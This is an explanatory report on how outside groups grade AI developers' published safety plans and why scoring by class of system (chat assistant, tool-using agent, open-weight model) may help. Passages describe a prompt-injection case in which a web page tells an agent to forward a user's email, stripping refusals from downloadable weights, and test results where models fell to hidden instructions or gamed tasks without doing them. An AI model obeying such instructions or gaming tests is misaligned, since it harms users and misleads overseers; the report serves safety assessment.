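# Assessing AI developers' published safety plans by class of system

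## What AI safety plans are and why the class of system matters

An AI safety plan is a public document in which an AI developer explains how it will identify, measure and limit serious risks from its own technology. Most of these risks are catastrophic ones, such as help with making biological weapons or an AI that escapes human control. Developers have their own names for the document: Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. ("Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable AI of the day.)

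Outside groups grade these plans, usually with one grade for the plan or for the whole company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades whole companies, and it gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and the French developer Mistral the lowest. A company-wide grade suits a company with one product, but many developers offer several quite different products, and a promise that makes one of them safer can do almost nothing for another. An assessor can instead score the plan once for each class of system, meaning a group of systems whose capabilities and manner of deployment give them similar risks.

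### What a plan contains

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve plans in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found nine recurring elements. Most of them, as METR describes them, fit into a chain of if-then promises. The developer picks the dangers it will watch for, decides how much dangerous ability is too much, and tests its models. If a model has that much ability, the developer adds protection, and if the protection isn't good enough, it stops.

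The dangers that safety plans cover most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. Some developers also test whether a system can copy itself across servers, manipulate people on a large scale, or deceive its makers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a minority look beyond catastrophic risks to unlawful discrimination at scale and child sexual exploitation.

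A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a plan requires stronger safeguards. Version 2 of OpenAI's plan has two levels for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can use laboratory equipment to complete the whole engineering process for a biological threat without a human. OpenAI promises safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. METR found thresholds in nine of the twelve plans, all except those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA.

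A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk. All twelve developers describe safeguards for deployment, such as filters, monitoring or limits on access. Eleven also promise to protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's involvement.

In December 2025, METR counted nine developers whose safety plans gave conditions for halting deployment and eight whose plans gave conditions for halting development. Two of the largest developers have since loosened their commitments. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of the plans sentence by sentence. Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for models that reach its "high" risk threshold. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and in version 3.0 of its plan it promises to delay only for as long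 as it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors.

The last part is governance, which covers who decides, who checks the decision, and how the plan itself may change. All twelve plans address governance, but at very different lengths.

A safety plan differs from a system card, which developers publish with a release to give the test results and safeguards for that model or system. The card describes what the developer did for that release to meet the standing commitments in its plan. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a specimen plan for an imaginary developer, commits the developer to writing a separate report on each model before putting it on the market. Outsiders need the cards to tell whether the developer kept its commitments, and they need the plan because without one the developer can look at the test results first and decide afterwards what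 counts as acceptable.

### From voluntary promises to legal duties

METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first plan that September. OpenAI published a beta version of its own in December, and Google DeepMind published its plan in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which included a voluntary promise to publish a safety plan. Four more companies signed later.

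Twelve of the twenty signatories had published safety plans by December 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), more than half of the twelve announced their plans that year. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

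The number of developers with a published plan has barely changed since, and Zhu still counted twelve in September 2026. The documents change a good deal. Zhu collected 43 texts from those twelve developers, including nine versions of Anthropic's policy and nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version number. More than twelve developers may have plans, because European rules can require a company to send its plan to a regulator, and the public may never see it.

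Those rules come from the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risk. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps (DLA Piper, 2025). A provider can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose detailed requirements apply only to companies that choose to sign. Signatories must have a safety plan that meets the Code's criteria and must give it to the EU's AI Office, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

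California went further on publication. After its governor vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024, legislators passed SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described as much narrower. SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). It requires a "large frontier developer" to write a plan, comply with it and post it prominently on its website. The law's computing threshold is higher than the EU's.

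New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and the state opened a registration portal for developers on November 10, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Only large developers, those whose revenue combined with their affiliates' exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must publish a plan. Smaller developers of such models must still publish a basic report on each one and tell the state about serious incidents, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the beginning of 2027 and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

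As of December 2026, the European and Californian duties already apply, and those in New York and Illinois take effect within weeks. Congress has passed nothing comparable. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that a pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, but that one of its two sponsors now wants stronger state laws to survive. More states may act in the meantime. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes a Utah legislator who withdrew a bill requiring published safety protocols but plans to reintroduce it.

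Whether a developer needs a plan depends on the amount of computing used to develop a model and, in California and New York, also on the size of the company. It doesn't depend on whether people use the model through a chat window or download it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only the developers of models. A developer that meets the thresholds can therefore satisfy the duty to publish with a single plan for everything it builds.

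### One developer, three systems

Tarn is an invented company that is well above the line. It has trained a large model, whose weights it keeps private, and a somewhat smaller one, whose weights it has posted on the internet. A model here is only the trained network. A system is the model as people encounter it, with its tools, safeguards, permissions and users, and Tarn has three systems.

Tarn's chat assistant runs the large model on Tarn's servers, and people type questions into a web page. Its agent runs the same model but can also browse the web, read the user's email and make payments, and it may work for hours on one task. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) similarly defines an AI agent as a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks, uses tools, and needs relatively little human intervention. Tarn's smaller model is what the same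 report calls an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machine.

Now suppose that Tarn promises in its plan to filter users' requests for dangerous help.

The promise is meaningful for the assistant because every request goes through Tarn's servers, where a second program checks it and can block it before the large model answers. Tarn can notice when an account keeps trying to get past this filter and close the account. When somebody discovers a wording that slips past it, Tarn can fix the filter that afternoon for all users at once. Some requests will still get through, but Tarn can respond to them.

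For the agent, the same filter covers part of the danger. It will catch a user who asks for help with an attack, but it won't help when a user asks for a hotel booking and the agent opens a web page with hidden instructions to forward the user's email to a stranger. It also won't help if the agent picks a harmful way to do a harmless job. Other promises matter more here: narrow permissions, human approval before money moves, and monitoring of what the agent does as well as what the user typed.

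Request filters, refusal training and account bans add very little safety to Tarn's downloadable model. The model runs on the downloader's own computer, so Tarn never receives the requests and can't filter them. If Tarn shipped a filter with the weights, a downloader with bad intentions would delete it. Training the model to refuse does change the weights themselves, but a downloader can undo the refusals with a little more training. Tarn also has no account to close and no way to recall the copies. The most useful commitments therefore cover what Tarn does before release, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data, testing a copy after its own engineers have removed the refusals, or deciding not to post the weights at all.

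Other safeguards besides filtering also depend on the developer controlling access to the model. METR's specimen plan suggests identity checks for customers who want a model's advanced cyberattack abilities, and these work only if the developer decides who can use the model. Protecting the weights matters greatly for Tarn's assistant, since a thief who copied the large model could use it without any filter, but it does nothing for weights that Tarn has already posted. METR's plan accounts for this by requiring its imaginary developer to provide strong security only for models at least as capable as some model that the public can already download.

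Capability thresholds don't separate the three systems well either. Signatories to the EU Code define their risk levels by what a model can do, and may add other measures. Tarn's assistant and agent share a model, so on capability alone they have the same risk level, although only one of them can spend the user's money. Developers can account for such differences elsewhere in the plan. In METR's draft, the developer chooses which risks to study by considering both the model's abilities and what the draft calls affordances, which include tool use, lack of oversight, number of users and contact with other AI systems.

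Tarn's single plan could promise a result instead of a filter, as OpenAI does when it requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a High model. Read literally, such a promise covers every class of system, because a filter that anyone can delete wouldn't meet it. An assessor therefore shouldn't mark a plan down merely for being general. But a reader of a general plan still has to guess what the developer would do about weights it no longer controls, and whether it has a good answer.

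Scoring by class makes the assessor ask which systems each safeguard protects. The assessor starts with a risk profile for each class, which lists the harms the class could cause, how they could happen, how likely and severe they are, and which safeguards bear on them. The profile is the basis for a benchmark, which is the set of criteria for scoring the plan and the level required on each. (AI researchers also use "benchmark" for a test of what a model can do, but "capability test" is a less confusing name.) A criterion on filtering requests would weigh heavily in the benchmark for Tarn's assistant, less in the one for its agent, and close to nothing in the one for its downloadable model. A company-wide assessment would credit Tarn once for its filter, and the total wouldn't show where the filter doesn't reach.

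### Who would use the scores

Stelling and colleagues list several groups that can use an assessment of safety plans, including regulators, investors, campaigners and businesses that build AI into their products. Most are interested in something narrower than the developer as a whole.

A regulator has limited staff and many pages to read. The Paypers reports that New York's new AI office and a research centre at Binghamton University will review companies' plans together, and the reviewers could use a low score for Tarn's agent to decide which passages to question first. A hospital that wants the chat assistant can ignore the downloadable model for that contract, while a firm about to give the agent access to its accounts needs to know what Tarn has promised about permissions and monitoring. An insurer similarly covers the use of a particular product and wants to price that use. The public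 has the strongest interest in the downloadable model, because the people a misused copy might harm have no contract with Tarn, and Tarn can't switch the copy off.

Scoring each class separately means someone has to decide which systems belong together, and each additional benchmark adds judgements that people can disagree about. For a developer with only one class of system, it adds nothing to an ordinary assessment whose criteria already fit that class.

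That may be partly why nobody seems to have fully assessed developers' plans by class of system. Stelling and colleagues survey the earlier assessments, which include the Future of Life Institute's index, the website AI Lab Watch, previous ratings by their own organisation SaferAI, and two sets of criteria that were proposed but not applied by their authors. They describe none of these as scoring by class of system, and their own study gives each developer's plan one overall percentage. No later public scheme appears to score a developer's plan separately for each class of system, though a regulator or an insurer could well have an unpublished one that does.

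## How existing company-wide assessments work and what they found

In 2023, before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, fifteen researchers scored AI companies' statements about safety against 42 practices that the British government had proposed. LCFI, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, reported that no company met more than 82% of them. SaferAI, a research organisation, later scored published safety plans and gave the best one 34%.

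A percentage score in this field means very little unless you know which criteria it is based on. Scores fell by more than half between the two assessments because the groups used different criteria and read different documents, not because companies had become that much less careful. The British list described practices that were then emerging in the AI industry, while SaferAI took its criteria from industries like nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to learn how to manage risk.

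Several more developed schemes now exist. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung give criteria that anyone can use to grade a plan, but they published no grades of their own. SaferAI's study, by Stelling and colleagues, scores the text of twelve plans. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on what they do as well as what they promise. Its fourth edition, from July 2026, appears to be the latest.

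### What the assessors look for

Alaga and colleagues sort their seven criteria into three categories. Effectiveness covers whether the plan would keep risks to an acceptable level if the developer followed it. Adherence covers whether the developer will follow it, and assurance covers whether outsiders can tell. Each criterion has a few indicators, 21 in all, that make it more concrete.

Credibility is one of the two effectiveness criteria. The grader first looks for a causal pathway from the plan's measures to the result the developer wants. If a developer promises to add a request filter once its model passes a certain biology test, the grader would want reasons to think that the test detects the dangerous ability and that the filter would stop people from using it. Next the grader looks for evidence, such as experiments or case studies, and finally for agreement among experts, which Alaga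 and colleagues treat as weaker support because experts may be biased.

A plan can follow every current best practice and still score poorly on credibility. The paper points out that the ideal plan might lean towards not training any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe. If that's right, current best practice isn't good enough, and a grader's marks should reflect that.

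The other effectiveness criterion is robustness, or how well the plan would work if the developer had misjudged something. A developer earns credit for adding safeguards before a model needs them, using several tests so that one can reveal errors in another, trying to break its own plan, and revising it regularly. Alaga and colleagues want graders to consider whether the extra protection justifies the added burden.

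SaferAI's scheme is much more detailed. Stelling and colleagues use 65 criteria, which they took from an earlier paper by Campos and colleagues and grouped into four equally weighted dimensions:

- Risk identification covers which dangers the developer has considered, how it looks for new ones, and whether it has worked out how they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the developer will accept and how it measures whether it is getting close.
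- Risk treatment covers the safeguards, the evidence that they work, and monitoring after release.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who checks the decision, and what the public gets to see.

Each criterion has a checklist. The criterion on risk tolerance, the most risk that the developer is willing to accept, requires a plan to state a tolerance for each area of risk. The plan can state it as a quantity, such as a number of deaths for biological weapons or an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks, or describe a scenario. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose criteria they call aspirational, because regulators and investors may expect an AI developer's plan to give the same kind of assurance as a nuclear operator's.

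The Future of Life Institute grades companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Only four indicators, which make up one domain, concern the safety plan. They have the same names as SaferAI's dimensions because the institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators for that domain. The other 33 include whether outside experts test a company's models before release, how good its whistleblowing policy is, how it responded to serious incidents, and what it supplies to the military. The six domains count equally, so the safety plan makes up a sixth of a company's overall grade.

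### How they arrive at a grade

SaferAI's researchers scored 12 plans on 65 criteria, producing 780 scores. They used a seven-step scale: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A plan gets 0 if it never mentions a subject, 10 if it barely acknowledges it, and 50 if it has a structured approach with important gaps. The steps are closer together at the ends because Stelling and colleagues thought it especially important to distinguish nothing from almost nothing.

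Scores under this system depend heavily on wording. A developer that "may consider" a measure scores lower than one that "will" take it, because a plan is supposed to settle such decisions before the danger arrives. Some criteria offer two ways to reach the same goal, and only the better one counts. For example, a developer that doesn't test its own models rigorously can still get full marks if it arranges for outsiders to do so.

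One researcher scored the first three dimensions, a second scored governance, and two more reviewed everything for consistency. SaferAI published over 100,000 words explaining the scores and suggesting improvements. It included quotations from the plans, so a developer that disputes a score can find the exact sentence at issue.

The main weakness of the checklists, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, is that they record whether a plan makes a promise but can't establish whether the promise is a good one. A developer can score well for having capability thresholds even if it sets them so high that a dangerous model wouldn't reach them. It can also score well for promising an outside audit even if the auditor it hires lacks the expertise or independence to find anything. A grader who applied the credibility criterion would have to object in both cases, but would need to know much more than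 the plan says.

The Future of Life Institute leaves far more to its graders' judgment. Its staff collected public documents, news reports and companies' survey answers up to June 3, 2026, and sorted them by indicator. Five of the nine companies answered the survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. The graders, seven outside experts, then gave each company one letter grade for each domain within their own field. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades for each company.

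The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so a reviewer who thinks one flaw ruins an otherwise thorough plan can give it a low grade. A SaferAI researcher would have to count the same flaw as one item among 65. But two reviewers who both give a C may have different reasons. Readers can't check those reasons, because the institute publishes only some of the reviewers' comments and keeps their individual grades confidential.

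Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to grade plans with the rubric. The simplest is a survey, in which outside researchers each fill in their own grades. In a Delphi study, the researchers then meet to discuss their reasons and may change their grades afterwards. In an audit, the auditor would also see confidential documents and talk to key staff. In all three, graders give the plan a letter on each criterion, from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"), based on how far the plan meets the criterion, how much room for improvement it leaves, and whether the developer's effort matches the stakes.

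The paper acknowledges several problems with its rubric. Many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, so scores may be inconsistent, and the judgement required limits how many people could credibly do the grading. Graders may also struggle to distinguish between six grades. The list of seven criteria is probably incomplete, and the rubric weights them equally even though some surely matter more than others. The most awkward problem for a developer is that the rubric contains no sample commitments, so a company that gets a D on robustness may not learn from it what to write instead.

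### What they found

The scores below come from the March 2026 version of SaferAI's study. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so its current scores may differ.

| Developer | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
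| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
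| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

Anthropic's 34%, one of the three highest scores, is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. Version 3 came out in February 2026, after SaferAI had finished scoring, so the score doesn't apply to Anthropic's current, looser commitments. Anthropic had also published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, but SaferAI scored the older policy because it was more comprehensive.

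The other caveat is that SaferAI helped G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, write its plan, as the study discloses. The graders may have been fair, but a plan drafted with SaferAI's help is likely to contain the things SaferAI looks for. G42's lead over Meta comes mostly from governance, where it scored 38% to Meta's 15%, and a sceptical reader could start by checking the published reasons for those scores.

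Developers received many of the low scores simply because their plans don't make the promise being assessed. None of the twelve developers describes a process for discovering kinds of danger that nobody has thought of yet, and all scored between 0 and 10% on that point. None publishes estimates of how likely or how severe its risk scenarios are. Most plans cover between two and four areas of risk and don't explain why they leave out the rest. Cohere, however, says it leaves out AI that copies itself because it considers the research on such risks too immature.

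Only Meta and xAI publish concrete accounts of how a catastrophe could happen. In one of Meta's scenarios, an AI system carries out every step of an attack on a company network that has all the recommended protections, perhaps to demand a ransom. Outsiders can challenge a scenario like that much more easily than a plan that only lists "cyber" as an area of concern.

The last row of the table shows what Stelling and colleagues call the peer ceiling, which adds up the highest score any developer achieved on each criterion, using the usual weights. A plan that adopted the best provision from any developer's plan on every criterion would score 54%. That is three times the median, so most developers could improve a lot just by copying each other. The gap is largest in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. In risk analysis and evaluation, the ceiling is only 39%, which suggests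 that nobody in the industry has a good method yet for deciding how much risk to accept and measuring how close a model has come to it.

But the calculation depends on whether any developer can adopt any provision. If the best monitoring promise comes from a company that runs its models on its own servers, a company that releases its model weights can get the points by copying the promise, even though it can't do the monitoring.

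SaferAI first rated companies in October 2024, on a scale of up to 5. It reported in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that every company was still far from "strong" risk management, meaning a grade above 4. A later round gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The March study put the same five companies in the same order, with each score within two points of the earlier one.

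The Future of Life Institute uses the American grade point scale, on which an A+ is worth 4.3 and an F 0. The table leaves out four of the six domains in the institute's assessment.

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Safety plan | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
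| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Existential safety means readiness for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. It's the weakest domain across the industry, and six of the nine companies failed it. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest, with a D+ each, mainly because of their research and support for outside researchers. The reviewers found no explicit safety strategy at either company.

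In the safety plans domain, the reviewers complained that thresholds are rarely quantitative, so the public can't know what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. They also found that nobody has firm authority to act. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and xAI's plan doesn't name anyone to decide what to do when a model crosses a threshold. Several leading companies also lost credit for weakening their promises to pause.

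Even this domain's grades reflect more than the plans. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have never published one but got a D-, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. xAI has a plan and got a D. The reviewers may have thought xAI's plan was worth only slightly more than no plan at all, but we can't infer that from the grades alone.

### Why the rankings differ

SaferAI rates Meta (21%) just above Google DeepMind (20%). AI Lab Watch, a website on which Zach Stein-Perlman rated AI companies until September 2025, also gave Google DeepMind 20% but gave Meta only 5%. The institute also rates Google DeepMind well above Meta.

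Much of the disagreement comes from what each assessor counts as evidence. Stelling and colleagues read only the plans. Meta's plan contains explicit risk scenarios and fairly detailed commitments to monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases like "if deemed necessary", which lowered its score. The other two assessments also consider evidence such as safety research and system cards. Google DeepMind has a substantial research record, but SaferAI's scoring does not count it.

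That can't be the whole explanation, though. In the domain for safety plans, the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers SaferAI's indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence, and the reviewers still graded Google DeepMind (C) above Meta (C-). They praised Google DeepMind for tying its protection of model weights to security levels from RAND, a research organisation. They also praised Meta's threat scenarios but found its plan inadequate on chemical and biological risks. A scoring system with fixed weights limits how much a weakness like that can lower a plan's score, whereas a reviewer who considers biological weapons the worst danger can base the grade on it. Both companies had also updated their plans by the time the reviewers saw them, so SaferAI and the reviewers may have graded slightly different texts.

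Small scoring changes could also alter SaferAI's ranking. Averaging the four dimension scores in the table puts Meta about three quarters of a point ahead of Google DeepMind. Raising a score from 25% to 50% on a criterion of average weight adds about 0.4 points to the total, so two such changes in Google DeepMind's favour would bring the companies level. Stelling and colleagues concede that the boundary between those two scores isn't always sharp. AI Lab Watch's 15-point gap is too large for a couple of close calls to explain, and reflects a different idea of what to measure.

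So a business that asks which of the two companies is safer will get different answers from competent assessors, and neither answer is wrong. SaferAI's scores are the better guide to what a company has committed to do, while the broader grades are better for judging how seriously it takes safety in general. The business can't tell from either whether the commitments cover the product it wants to buy.

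### Where the class of system disappears

SaferAI's first ratings used every public document a company had, including system cards. Stelling and colleagues stopped using system cards, for two good reasons. First, a plan is a standing commitment, whereas a system card or research paper may describe something the developer did only once. For example, Anthropic wrote in 2022 about open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model freely to see what goes wrong. If the current plan doesn't mention the practice, an outsider can't know whether the company still does it. Second, scoring every document would favour large developers, which publish much more than others.

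The remaining reason is that cards vary in depth and detail, even between models from the same developer, which makes consistent scoring difficult. This is a sensible worry for a study that compares twelve companies, but leaving out the cards removes the documents most likely to show how one company's systems differ. Some of the variation is surely uneven paperwork, but some may exist because the systems are different and need different tests and safeguards.

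Without the cards, a promise gets the same score regardless of how many systems it protects. Tarn, the fictional developer, would keep its points for filtering requests even if it shut down the assistant and the agent and offered only the downloadable model.

When the Future of Life Institute examines individual models, it looks only at each company's flagship, reviewing how it was tested before release and how it behaves on public safety tests. The Institute chooses companies mainly for having deployed the most capable models. Focusing on flagships makes sense if new dangers appear first in the most capable models, and it limits the evidence to an amount that seven reviewers can read.

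Tarn's flagship is the large private model, so the reviewers would learn a lot about the model behind the assistant and the agent, and very little about the smaller one that anyone can download and modify. One of the institute's indicators is whether a company prevents people from removing a model's safeguards through further training. Tarn can prevent this for the large model by refusing to let customers retrain it, but it can't for the smaller one. A reviewer who has to give Tarn a single grade can only average the two results or ignore one of the models.

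eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns its readers, many of whom buy software for businesses, that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use. Tests of individual models suggest that this matters. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a set of tests that the start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. In one of them, attackers hid malicious instructions in material that a model had to process. Within fifteen attempts they got the better of Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, and of NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones.

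Google's results also depended on the model and the test. Gemini 4 Argon was the best at resisting hidden instructions. In a different test, Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited loopholes to score well without doing the task 62.8% of the time, against 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Because the tests differ, these results don't prove that Flash is the worse model overall, and neither test measures a company's safety plan. But a customer who chose Flash because of Google's C or Argon's performance would be relying on evidence about the company or a different model.

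Alaga and colleagues leave more room for such differences. They note that a developer could draw a separate red line for decisions about open-sourcing a system, and that it could assess the world into which it releases a system as well as the system's abilities. But a grader who uses their rubric still gives the whole plan one credibility grade. A grader might think Tarn's plan would keep the assistant's risks acceptable, would probably not be enough for the agent, and would do almost nothing for the downloadable model, yet would have to express all of this in one letter. When the rubric appeared, only four companies had published plans, and one grade per criterion was enough for its main purpose, which was to compare the plans and encourage improvement.

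A plan can also lose points because it focuses on different risks from those the assessment emphasises. METR notes that NVIDIA's and Cohere's plans emphasise domain-specific risks and don't focus solely on catastrophic ones. SaferAI gave them 16% and 8% respectively. These low scores may partly reflect criteria that fit other companies' plans better, but it's hard to excuse them entirely on those grounds. Cohere also got 7% for governance, and any company can write down who makes its decisions, whatever risks it worries about.

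Mistral came last in the institute's index. When the news agency AFP asked for comment, the company said the framework isn't suited to its approach to developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that people can download and modify, whereas the three companies at the top of the index develop closed ones.

A company that posts its weights can't do much to stop people from retraining them, so it will do badly on the indicator that covers this, whatever it writes in its plan. But most of Mistral's F has other causes. Any company can publish a safety plan, set up a whistleblowing policy and answer a survey, and Mistral had done none of these, even though it promised a plan at Seoul in 2024. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models, and they scored more than twice as high.

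The retraining indicator also isn't clearly unfair to Mistral. A model whose safeguards anyone can strip is a danger to the public, and a company shouldn't escape a low mark by choosing a kind of release that makes protection impossible. Mistral could reasonably ask for a benchmark that also credits the precautions a company can take before it posts the weights.

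## Sorting AI systems into classes

Anyone writing a benchmark that is fair to a company like Mistral first has to decide which systems belong together. Regulators, developers and researchers already sort AI systems in several ways: by the legal category of their use, by what they can do, by how much harm to expect, and by how people get access to them. Most of these schemes are meant to determine how strict the rules should be. Someone scoring safety plans also needs to know which safeguards can work, so a useful class groups systems for which the same safeguards would be effective.

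### Legal categories

The EU's AI Act has two separate classifications, one for uses of AI and one for general-purpose models. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* describes four levels of risk for uses. The Act bans uses with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, such as recruitment and diagnosing disease, must meet strict requirements on testing and human supervision. Providers of limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, mainly have transparency duties. The Act does not regulate uses at the lowest level, such as spam filters and video games.

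*Risk levels*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that these levels apply only to AI systems and that general-purpose models have special requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the ones recorded in the most advanced models. This standard therefore rises as the best models improve, while the computing threshold for presuming systemic risk stays fixed until the Commission changes it.

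The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the EU AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the duties for high-risk systems, as the law firm White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
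| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency rules, and enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

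Legal categories are good at identifying harm to the people affected by how a system is used. The same model matters much more to a loan applicant when a bank uses it to refuse loans than when the bank uses it to sort email. But these categories fit Tarn's systems badly. Its assistant is a chatbot, so it falls under limited risk, even though the model behind it may pose systemic risk. Its agent has no fixed level, because one customer may use it to book hotels and another to screen job applicants. The four levels also sort systems by intended use, which is a poor guide to how a terrorist might use one.

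While the EU was still negotiating the Act, *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), from the think tank The Future Society, proposed a single three-tier scale instead. The lowest tier was for generative AI systems and the two higher ones were for general-purpose models, with training compute as a rough measure of how general a model was. About ten companies had models in the top tier and about 14 had models in the middle one. Six companies had models in both, so a scheme that sorted companies instead of models could not have placed them clearly in one tier.

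### Capability thresholds

Developers mostly sort their models by dangerous ability, but their levels don't line up between companies, which makes them hard for an assessor to borrow. METR quotes the levels side by side. Microsoft has four, from low to critical, and OpenAI has two. Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, for AI that speeds up AI research, and for misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developer didn't intend.

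Companies can use the same label for different capabilities. Microsoft rates a model "High" if it gives an expert meaningful help with a novel chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. OpenAI's "High" covers help for novices with known threats, while novel threats come under "Critical". An assessor who put every "High" model in one class would be relying on thresholds that each company had set for itself.

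A model has a separate level for each kind of danger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A CB-1 model gives significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the rare experts that a well-resourced team would need to make a novel one. For cyberattacks, a Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known techniques but cannot complete a large operation without people. A Tier 2 model can run the whole operation alone and invent new methods.

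Capability levels account for a danger that legal categories miss, since a model that can help make a weapon can do so whatever its developer sells it for. These levels also give early warning. METR quotes the EU Code's requirement that at least one of a developer's risk tiers be one the model hasn't reached, so a company can't pass its highest level and continue without defining another.

Their weakness is that every product built on the same model gets the same level, as with Tarn's assistant and agent. Some developers correct for this. NVIDIA's risk categories also depend on the intended use and the level of autonomy. One of Anthropic's threat models for autonomous AI applies only to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some ability to act alone and hide what they are doing. Reliance and access depend on the deployment, so testing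 the model alone cannot establish them.

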